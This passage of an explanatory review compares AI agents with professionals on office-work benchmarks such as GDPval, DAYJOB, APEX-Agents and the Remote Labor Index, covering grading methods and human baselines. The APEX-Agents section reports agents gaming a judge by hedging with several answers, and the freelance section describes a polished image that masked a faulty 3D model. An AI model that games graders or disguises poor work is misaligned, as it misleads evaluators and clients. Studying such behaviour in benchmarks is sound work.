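Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most later users of the tasks rely on AI graders alone. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares two agents' deliverables on the public tasks and picks the better one. *WorkFactory* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test small models, reproduces the judge's instructions to consider correctness, completeness, usability and professional quality, and not to guess which model did the work.

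The results are converted to ratings with the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 266 points means Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The professionals' deliverables have no rating, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 is far above human level or below it. Entering those deliverables as another competitor would give them a rating.

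Surprising results are also hard to interpret without human graders. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra may have done less thorough work, or the AI judge may give longer deliverables higher scores even when a professional would find them no more useful.

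*BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts human working times from model results, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro rate each GDPval deliverable from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success. Gemini never saw the professional's work, and *BRIDGE* calls its ratings at best a proxy for experts' preferences. These success rates can't be compared with OpenAI's win-or-tie rates, although both come from the same tasks.

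### Rubrics and the human's own deliverable

AI graders usually do better when a rubric breaks the judgement into small checks. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks involving text, images and other media, applied GDPval's agreement formula to individual pass-or-fail rubric items. Human experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the AI grader 96.2% of the time. When the AI grader wrongly failed an item, it was often because it required exact wording where the experts accepted an equivalent.

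Agreement is not always that high. *PRBench* (2025) tested graders on rubrics for professional reasoning using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.59 between two experts and about 0.61 between the best AI grader and the experts. The AI grader in *MKA* reached 0.91. An AI grader can therefore compare well with experts either because the items are clear or because the experts also disagree with each other.

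A comparison with people can be unfair even with perfect agreement, because the rubric itself can favour one side. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks from China's financial industry, each with a real deliverable produced by a professional. Wang and colleagues wrote one rubric for each task from that deliverable. If the professional's fund report contains a table of monthly returns, for example, such a rubric may require one, and an agent that presents the same information in a chart would lose points. The professional's document meets every requirement because the requirements were taken from it. Wang and colleagues call a human win under this rubric close to tautological, and they don't use the rubric for their main comparison.

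For that comparison they wrote a second rubric from other professionals' documents of the same type:

| Deliverable | Mean score out of 100 | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 73.7 | 8 |
| Codex | 70.3 | 3 |
| Qoder | 70.2 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 69.6 | 7 |

The professionals came first, but the margins of error overlap, and Wang and colleagues counted exact ties as human wins. The professionals did better on structure, accurate data, compliance and presentation, while Qoder scored best on depth of analysis and disclosure of risks. Four AI models did all the grading, and no finance professional checked whether the rubric rewarded the right things. The rubric comes from human documents, so it may favour the way people usually arrange them.

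The professionals' score of 73.7 means that real work from the financial industry met only about three-quarters of the standards that Wang and colleagues found in similar documents. An agent that scores 70% on a rubric of this kind may therefore be close to human level, even though that score looks low. GDPval avoids this difficulty in interpreting scores because its expert graders compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's, without knowing which is which.

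### Complete instructions and a single attempt

GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each request contains the full instructions, and the agent gets one attempt and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

GDPval tested how much the instructions matter by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions no longer told the agent where to find particular data, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. No professionals did the task from the short requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done worse by as much.

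Brand and Burnham add that the agent receives only the files it needs. An employee usually has to find those files among old drafts and material from other projects, and must keep the employer's policies and plans in mind. Brand and Burnham rate GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed, ahead of APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index.

They also found that some tasks are changing. More than half require research on the web, and two of the public tasks depend on pages that no longer open. About 5% of the tasks refer to a period as the future, though it has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. The professional had to make predictions, while a newer agent can look up what happened. This gives newer agents a small advantage over the professionals and the agents of 2025.

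Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change how professionals work without replacing whole jobs, with people spending more of their time on delegating and checking. The cost analysis by Patwardhan and colleagues shows how important the checking is. A public task takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 is about 90 times faster. But reviewing its deliverable takes an expert 109 minutes, and if the work isn't good enough, the expert has to do the task from scratch. The expected time is

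M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the agent's time, R the review time, H the professional's time and w the share of deliverables that the expert accepts. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the professional would lose time.

If the other figures stayed the same, experts would work about 2.3 times as fast with an agent whose work they accepted 84.9% of the time. Even if they always accepted its work, they would be only 3.6 times as fast, because they would still have to review it. The estimate understates the speedup in one respect, since an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the review misses.

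### Good enough to use: the MIT study

An employer may care more about whether an agent's work is usable than about whether it beats an expert's. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked people who do the work to judge whether AI output was usable. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, April 2026) reports their preliminary finding that models from late 2025 did minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks.

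The July version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does. The researchers collected up to two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. Workers with experience of the task rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without editing, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

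Across all tasks and models, including small and old models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the minimum standard rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Average success at that standard ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. The study's data end before GPT-5.2, so they don't cover the models that passed parity on GDPval.

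When a task took people ten times as long, the models' success rate fell only from 60% to about 53%. With the slope from METR's data for GPT-5, it would fall from 60% to about 18%. The difference remained when Mertens and colleagues controlled for occupation and model. METR's tasks are mostly programming, where one wrong step can make the whole result fail, while a long memo with a weak paragraph may still be usable.

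The sample favours AI somewhat, because GPT-4 had first removed tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save less than 10% of the time. The ratings also lack a human baseline, because the workers compared each answer with an average worker they imagined and never rated human answers on the same scale. Employees also hand in work that a manager sends back, so the share of AI answers that fell below the minimum, 40%, doesn't measure the gap between the models and people.

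## Reviewing case files: tax, accounting, law and banking

Unlike a GDPval task, a case review by a tax adviser, auditor or lawyer usually starts with a short request and a folder of documents, many of them irrelevant. The reviewer has to find the documents that matter, notice where they contradict each other, and raise problems the client didn't ask about. In late 2026, the best agents passed more than 80% of the tasks on APEX-Agents, one benchmark of such work, and about 11% on another, DAYJOB: Tax.

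Surge AI, which built DAYJOB, and Mercor, which built APEX-Agents, both sell training data and expert labour to AI developers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Both companies therefore benefit when a benchmark exposes a weakness that more data could fix. Mercor also benefits when agents look ready for office work, because it now helps other businesses evaluate and train their own agents, as its chief executive explains in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

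Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* offers developers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for sale, from the same network of experts that builds the company's benchmarks. Training on these tasks might improve a model's benchmark scores more than its performance on similar work elsewhere.

### The condo seller's deadline

Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026) opens with a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. Under the usual US rule, she can exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax if she lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates met it.

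It didn't tell her when she would stop meeting the two-year requirement. If she sells at the end of August 2027, the five years before the sale begin at the end of August 2022 and include exactly two years in which she lived there. If she sells later, they include less than two. She could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped from January to September 2027. Claude Opus mentioned this deadline in all five of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none of its five.

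Anna asked about two dates and both were safe, but Surge AI thinks a tax adviser should mention an important deadline even if the client doesn't know to ask. That standard is reasonable because property sales are often delayed, though the example doesn't show how many human advisers would meet it.

The benchmark has 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files. The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123. In one assignment, a company that services industrial silos assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but its crews' job log includes work in five states, which may create tax obligations in the other four. Another assignment includes a photograph of a handwritten receipt, which the agent must match with spending records to work out the value of the stock.

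An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria in the assignment's rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at each assignment, as in the earlier DAYJOB tests, these rates equal 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

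### How DAYJOB works

Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, describe the method used for the first two fields, healthcare and finance. Professionals wrote 130 tasks, which they estimated would take a colleague an average of 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 hours in finance. The requests are much shorter than GDPval's and come with many more files:

| | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance | GDPval, public tasks |
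|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of request | 49 words | 81 words | 337 words |
| Average number of files | 20 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Average number of rubric items | 56 | 66 | 48 |

The agent works in an isolated copy of a computer with a command line and a file editor, but no web access. It can't ask questions and is instructed to work out its role and the required deliverables from the files. When it finishes, an AI judge opens the deliverables, recalculates figures where necessary, and marks each criterion as met or not met.

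In one finance task, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund and asks whether there is any reason not to. The folder has 13 files. Someone had typed in the share prices by hand from screens of Bloomberg, a financial data service. One screen shows the share price of a company called Nerovexa in South African cents, but the person entered it as rand. A rand is 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million.

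The rubric for this task has 20 criteria. The agent must find the error, state its approximate size, and advise against sending the reports until someone corrects it. It must also find two smaller pricing errors and point out the risk of typing prices by hand. Other criteria forbid flagging correct prices. Without them, an agent could score well by calling every price suspicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the two smaller errors, which had a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. But it didn't flag the Nerovexa price and wrote that it had found no other reason to wait. If the colleague had fixed only what the agent reported, the client would have received reports that overstated its holdings by $25.7 million.

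Some mistakes of this kind reverse the advice. Qwen 3.8 Max was asked whether a company should print its own checks or pay someone else to do it. It counted electronic payments as printed checks, which gave 2,838 checks for 2025 instead of 138. The agent recommended outsourcing, which costs more at the true volume. Its calculations were consistent, so a manager who checked only the arithmetic would not have found the mistake.

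### How an agent can meet 90% of the requirements and still fail

In healthcare and finance, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so the pass rate depends on how an agent's mistakes are spread across tasks. If an agent does ten tasks with ten criteria each and meets 90 of the 100 criteria, it passes no tasks when it misses one criterion in each, but nine when all ten misses are in the same task.

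The pass rate also depends on the number of criteria. If an agent has a probability q of meeting each criterion, and its misses are independent, its chance of meeting all K criteria is q^K. With a 90% chance on each criterion, it passes 66% of tasks with four criteria, but only 0.5% of tasks with 50.

The table compares such an agent, on a rubric of 50 criteria, with Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best results in both fields.

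| Pass rule | Agent with a 90% chance on each criterion | Opus 5.5, healthcare | Opus 5.5, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 0.5% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one | 3.4% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria | 62% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

Opus 5.5 passes about as often as the imaginary agent under the most lenient rule but far more often under the strictest, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some attempts while others are flawless. Most models do much worse. Across the 30 model configurations tested, the median pass rate under the strict rule was 0.6% for healthcare attempts and 2.5% for finance attempts.

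The argument for the strict rule is that one mistake can make a deliverable useless. Finley and colleagues point out that an agent could find the Nerovexa error but give the wrong advice about when to release the reports. That attempt would fail only one of the 20 criteria, so it would pass under a 95% rule. The drawback is that the strict rule also fails an otherwise good report for a minor omission, because all criteria have equal weight.

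Other benchmarks are designed to separate the two kinds of mistake. Vals AI's *tax agent bench* weights each check from 1 to 3 and marks about 40% of them as essential to a correct answer. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for office work, lists several in law and finance that report both the share of tasks passed in full and a partial-credit score.

Strict grading also magnifies the judge's mistakes. When the AI judge for APEX-Agents was checked against experts, it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria they considered met. If a judge made mistakes at that rate, independently on each criterion, a perfect deliverable would pass 93% of the time with four criteria but only 38% with 50. Finley and colleagues don't report an error rate for DAYJOB's judge, so some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes. The judge runs on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model related to the winning one,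 and might favour it, though yes-or-no criteria leave less room for favouritism than a general opinion would.

The judge's mistakes would lower human professionals' scores too, but Finley and colleagues report no attempts by professionals, so the human level on DAYJOB is unknown.

### APEX-Agents: banking, consulting and law

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had professionals create the files by acting out projects. Teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers took roles such as partner and associate, with one person playing the customer, and spent five to ten days producing emails, spreadsheets, reports and slides. The projects produced 33 settings with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using those files.

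One banking task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. Brand and Burnham summarise a legal task in which the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under EU law. The task's folder also contains another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU.

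APEX-Agents tasks are much smaller than DAYJOB's. Experts estimated that they take 1.8 hours on average, and about nine in ten require only a written answer. Rubrics have between one and ten criteria, with an average of four, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent with about a 96% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 84% of tasks with four criteria, but only about 12% of tasks with 50. Rubric length alone could therefore explain much of the difference between scores on APEX-Agents and DAYJOB.

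The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Tasks passed on a single attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Vidgen and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | Brand and Burnham |
| September 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | Bennett and colleagues |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | Mercor |

In the latest results, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. The margins of error are more than four points, so these scores are too close to rank.

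Part of the rise comes from changes to the benchmark. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that agents were raising their scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one. The old judge checked only whether the right answer was included, so an agent that calculated a valuation with both the mean and the median could pass without choosing between them, which bankers normally have to do. In version 1.1, the judge gives such answers no credit.

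Bennett and colleagues also cut the benchmark to 80 tasks per field and added missing information to the files, which raised scores overall. Brand and Burnham had suspected that the benchmark's standard tools were lowering agents' scores. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 24.2% of the original tasks with a fixed set of office tools and 30.0% with a command line.

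Agents sometimes fail because they don't look for information. The instructions for version 1.1 tell them that emails and other files may contain the firm's preferences, such as which accounting convention to use. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15%. Those two did considerably better when they searched. An agent might search in one run and not in the next, which is one reason for inconsistent results. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model in September, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

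Human times have been published for APEX-Agents, but no human score to compare with the 84.2%. Vidgen and colleagues had experts do 96 of the original tasks from scratch, without having seen them before. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70, and found minor faults in 10% of the tasks. In describing this exercise, Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many of the experts' answers met the whole rubric.

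### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Mercor did publish a human score for accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study of 12 certified public accountants (CPAs) with an average of about five and a half years of experience, whom Mercor calls junior accountants. They did four tasks based on the month-end close, in which accountants check and finalise a company's books for the month. For each task, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and hand in a table of results.

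| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Opus 5 did better than even the best accountant. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but could not because the models did so well on their own. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the accountants' average in spring 2025.

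The cost of the human work is estimated from the median wage of US accountants. Barton's article doesn't state what the participants were actually paid, whether they got a bonus for accuracy, or who graded the results. The cost ratio of 49 to 1 also counts the accountants' mistakes twice, since the article already reports their lower accuracy separately. If their 37% is the share of criteria they met, perfect work in the same time would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times the model's cost.

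A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks suited the model. Their authors originally designed them to defeat AI models and gave them many requirements that were easy to overlook and depended on each other, so a person who missed one number could lose most of the points. The authors expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the participants did about as well as expected.

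The accountants also lacked the colleagues and knowledge of the company that an employee would normally have. The tasks left out talking to clients and deciding what to ask them. Barton concludes that AI is now better at well-defined accounting tasks of medium length, but does not claim that it can replace accountants. The study is good evidence for this limited conclusion because it gave people and agents the same work, but it included only four tasks.

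Those tasks were simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark, on which agents are far from perfect. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave agents 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Each task requires 7.5 files on average, which the agent must find among the company's records. In a typical sample task from Mercor, which has 24 criteria, the agent must reconcile a law firm's record of costs paid for clients with its general ledger.

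Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than any other model. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. When Benchek and colleagues examined poor attempts by the three best models, they attributed 59% to 79% of the failures to faulty reasoning. They attributed only about a quarter to failing to gather information or follow instructions.

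Mercor now uses 100 tasks, and the best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, meets 71.5% of the criteria. A share of criteria met can't be compared with the pass rates on APEX-Agents or DAYJOB. Mercor says the best agents still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try and cannot reliably close a company's books.

That conclusion is compatible with the accountant study, because one accountant working alone might also do badly on the full tasks. Barton notes that some benchmark tasks now take a group of experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help.

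### Legal work

Results for legal work vary as much as those for accounting. In January, Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.9% of the legal tasks in APEX-Agents, more than any other agent. Mercor's overall score of 84.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon includes legal tasks but doesn't show how many of those the model passed.

Agents do less well on Harvey LAB, which Mercor runs with the legal AI company Harvey. Attorneys wrote its 1,749 tasks, which cover 24 practice areas and require finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.4%, but doesn't specify whether this is the share of tasks passed or of criteria met. On RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation in which the two sides take turns making changes, Grok 4.7 scores highest, at 49.5%.

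Mercor lists no lawyers' scores for either benchmark, and guessing them would be risky because few people would have expected licensed accountants to average 37% on simplified accounting tasks.

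## Paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, most of which a client had paid a professional to complete. Every project includes the professional's deliverable, and people judge whether a client would have accepted the agent's work instead. In October 2025, the best agent passed six projects. The current leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has passed 51, or 21.25%.

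### The 240 projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the index. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, according to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). After removing samples that were incomplete or unsuitable, they added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere, including some found online.

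Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the finished deliverable. The professionals also reported how long the work took and what it cost. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large ones raise both averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

One client wanted five short animations to advertise new earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The input files were five pictures. Brand and Burnham report that the project took the freelancer 60 hours. Another client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment, and wanted three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a set of technical drawings.

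The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest include video, 3D modelling and computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, games, audio and architecture; others include data analysis, translation and web development. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects.

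### Would a client accept it?

The agent gets the brief and the input files, and has to finish without asking questions. An evaluator then compares its deliverable with the professional's and gives it one of three ratings:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is much lower in quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
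3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics first, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. If the professional's own deliverable has a small flaw, evaluators are supposed to forgive a similar flaw in the agent's.

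Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because evaluators will often agree when nearly all deliverables fail. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time.

The researchers' other checks are more useful. They reviewed every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, and two of the researchers re-examined 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

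Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. That was enough in 2025, when most deliverables had obvious faults, but Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as the deliverables improve.

Evaluators also know which deliverable came from the agent, unlike the graders in GDPval, and their training covers common AI mistakes. This helps them find hidden faults but may make them stricter. Mazeika and colleagues report no test in which a second freelancer did the same projects, so it is unknown how often an equally skilled person would succeed.

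The Center for AI Safety has tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the judge's developers adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as people had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%.

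The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated their success. To evaluate a 3D model, it has to open the file in professional software and inspect it from several sides, which is the kind of work AI agents do badly. An AI judge that agrees with human graders on weak AI models may therefore greatly overrate stronger ones.

### From six projects to 51

The table gives the best results in order. The numbers of projects are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a total of 240.

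| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 43 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 50 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

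The last three results come from the current leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group. *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) found that 15.80% was still the top score on 7 September, so these results are less than three months old. With 240 projects, a score of 21% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The increase from six projects to 51 is far too large to be chance.

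Some sources give Fable 5's score as 16.1% instead of 15.8%. Clark (2026) reported the higher figure in *Import AI 464* on 6 July. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% would be 35 passes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

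By 29 July, the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) gave 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators appear to have scored the missing projects later and accepted three of them.

The increase reflects better working conditions for the agents as well as better models. In 2025, agents usually had an hour per project, a $30 spending limit and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when a project required one. The spending limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. A second agent also criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second was satisfied or the spending limit was reached.

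More time and software did not help much by themselves. Brand and Burnham point out that Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and passed only nine projects. The critic may have made a larger difference, but the Center for AI Safety published no score for an older model with the new setup. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more directly because both had the critic and the same software, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects.

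### What failed and what passed

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the problems described in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Quality below professional standard | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Damaged, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
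| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some failures were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew people and objects out of simple shapes, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some web games worked, but their graphics were too poor for paid work.

The successful projects were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the music, and combined voice recordings with an intro and outro. Manus produced two Halloween advertisements for Facebook, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive map of happiness scores around the world. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 in total, an average of about $287, so it did not succeed only on the cheapest jobs.

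Newer agents make fewer crude mistakes, but their work can have faults that are harder to see. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too simple for professional work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make and deliver an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which would probably have pleased a client who looked at nothing else. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

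### Why models that pass GDPval fail here

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval but passed only 6.25% of the projects in the index. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index, though it had a higher reasoning setting on GDPval than on the index. Both benchmarks provide complete instructions, allow no questions and count ties in the agent's favour, so these features don't explain the gap.

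| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, writing and office documents | Design, video, 3D models, audio |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical deliverable | Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files | Several files, often in specialist formats |
| Question for graders | Which deliverable is better? | Would a client accept this one? |

The mix of fields is probably the largest cause. Agents passed projects that were mostly text, code or a single image, and failed those that required them to watch a video or inspect a 3D model to find their own mistakes. This weakness has little effect on writing reports or fixing bugs, but it does affect programming when the result is visual, such as a game.

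The choice of fields also directly affects the score. If the index had included 60 writing projects and Opus 5.5 had passed 48 of them, its automation rate would be 33% instead of 21%.

The projects' greater length seems to matter much less. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken, agents did as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. Agents still could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The result applies to this mixture of work and doesn't contradict METR's finding that agents fail more often on longer programming tasks.

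File formats cause some of the failures, partly because of the test setup. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the CAD program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers. The agents have to use free alternatives, while the freelancers could choose their own tools. This is a minor problem for code and ordinary office documents, which agents can create without specialist software.

The acceptance rule affects every kind of work, including code and documents. A GDPval grader can prefer a deliverable with a serious flaw if the professional's version is worse overall, but evaluators in the index fail a project as soon as they find a flaw that makes the deliverable unusable. Like DAYJOB's all-or-nothing grading, this rule most affects projects with many parts. An agent that produces good furniture layouts for the apartment but an unusable bathroom design fails the project.

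However, the rule can also be more lenient than GDPval's. A deliverable that meets the whole brief but looks slightly less polished than the professional's can pass in the index but would probably lose in GDPval. Measuring the effect of the rule would require grading the same deliverables under both methods.

The 21% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of an agent's chance of success on spreadsheets or bug fixes. The index is better evidence about commissions for design, video and 3D work, and it shows that agents still fail at most of these.

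### Upwork's 322 simpler jobs

For its own study, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork chose 322 jobs that agents had a reasonable chance of completing. The jobs came from eight fields, including writing, translation, accounting and software development. All had clear requirements and a fixed price paid in a single payment, and clients had paid freelancers to complete them. Upwork reports that 90% of the jobs had budgets of $10 to $200. Such simple jobs make up less than 6% of Upwork's sales volume.

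An expert freelancer wrote a rubric of five to 20 criteria for each job, and freelancers graded the agents' work against it. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion. The criteria don't cover tone or style, and Upwork acknowledges that a completed job may fall below professional standard. The rule is therefore more lenient than the one in the Remote Labor Index.

The agents did far better on these jobs, but still failed many of them. Aigazine reports that GPT-5 completed 30% of the engineering jobs by itself, while it passed 1.7% of the projects in the index, or four out of 240. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of the data science jobs, according to VentureBeat. eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans* describes agents missing details, misreading instructions and making formatting errors.

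When an agent failed a task, an expert explained what was wrong and the agent tried again. Each round of feedback took the expert about 20 minutes. Sonnet 4's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93%, and GPT-5's in engineering rose from 30% to 50%. Upwork advertises an improvement of "up to 70%", which seems to mean a relative increase, since GPT-5's gain of 20 percentage points is two-thirds of its original 30%.

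Those gains probably overstate what an outside expert's advice would add. The experts gave feedback on the same criteria used to judge whether the job was complete, so they could tell an agent exactly which ones it had missed. An agent could not have guessed some of the criteria from the job post. In one of Upwork's published examples, a client wants a medical blog post and promises to send the topic later, but the rubric requires a specific title about the causes of obesity and a specific doctor's name. Agents also got extra attempts, and some might have succeeded on a second try without any advice.

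Upwork earns its money from freelance work, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents need human experts. The conclusion is still plausible for small jobs like these, because the feedback was cheap. The experts had earned a combined total of a little over $1 million on Upwork for about 96,000 hours of work, or roughly $10 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute review costs about $3.50, which is less than 2% of the price of a $200 job but about a third of the price of a $10 one.

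## A working day among colleagues: CoworkerBench

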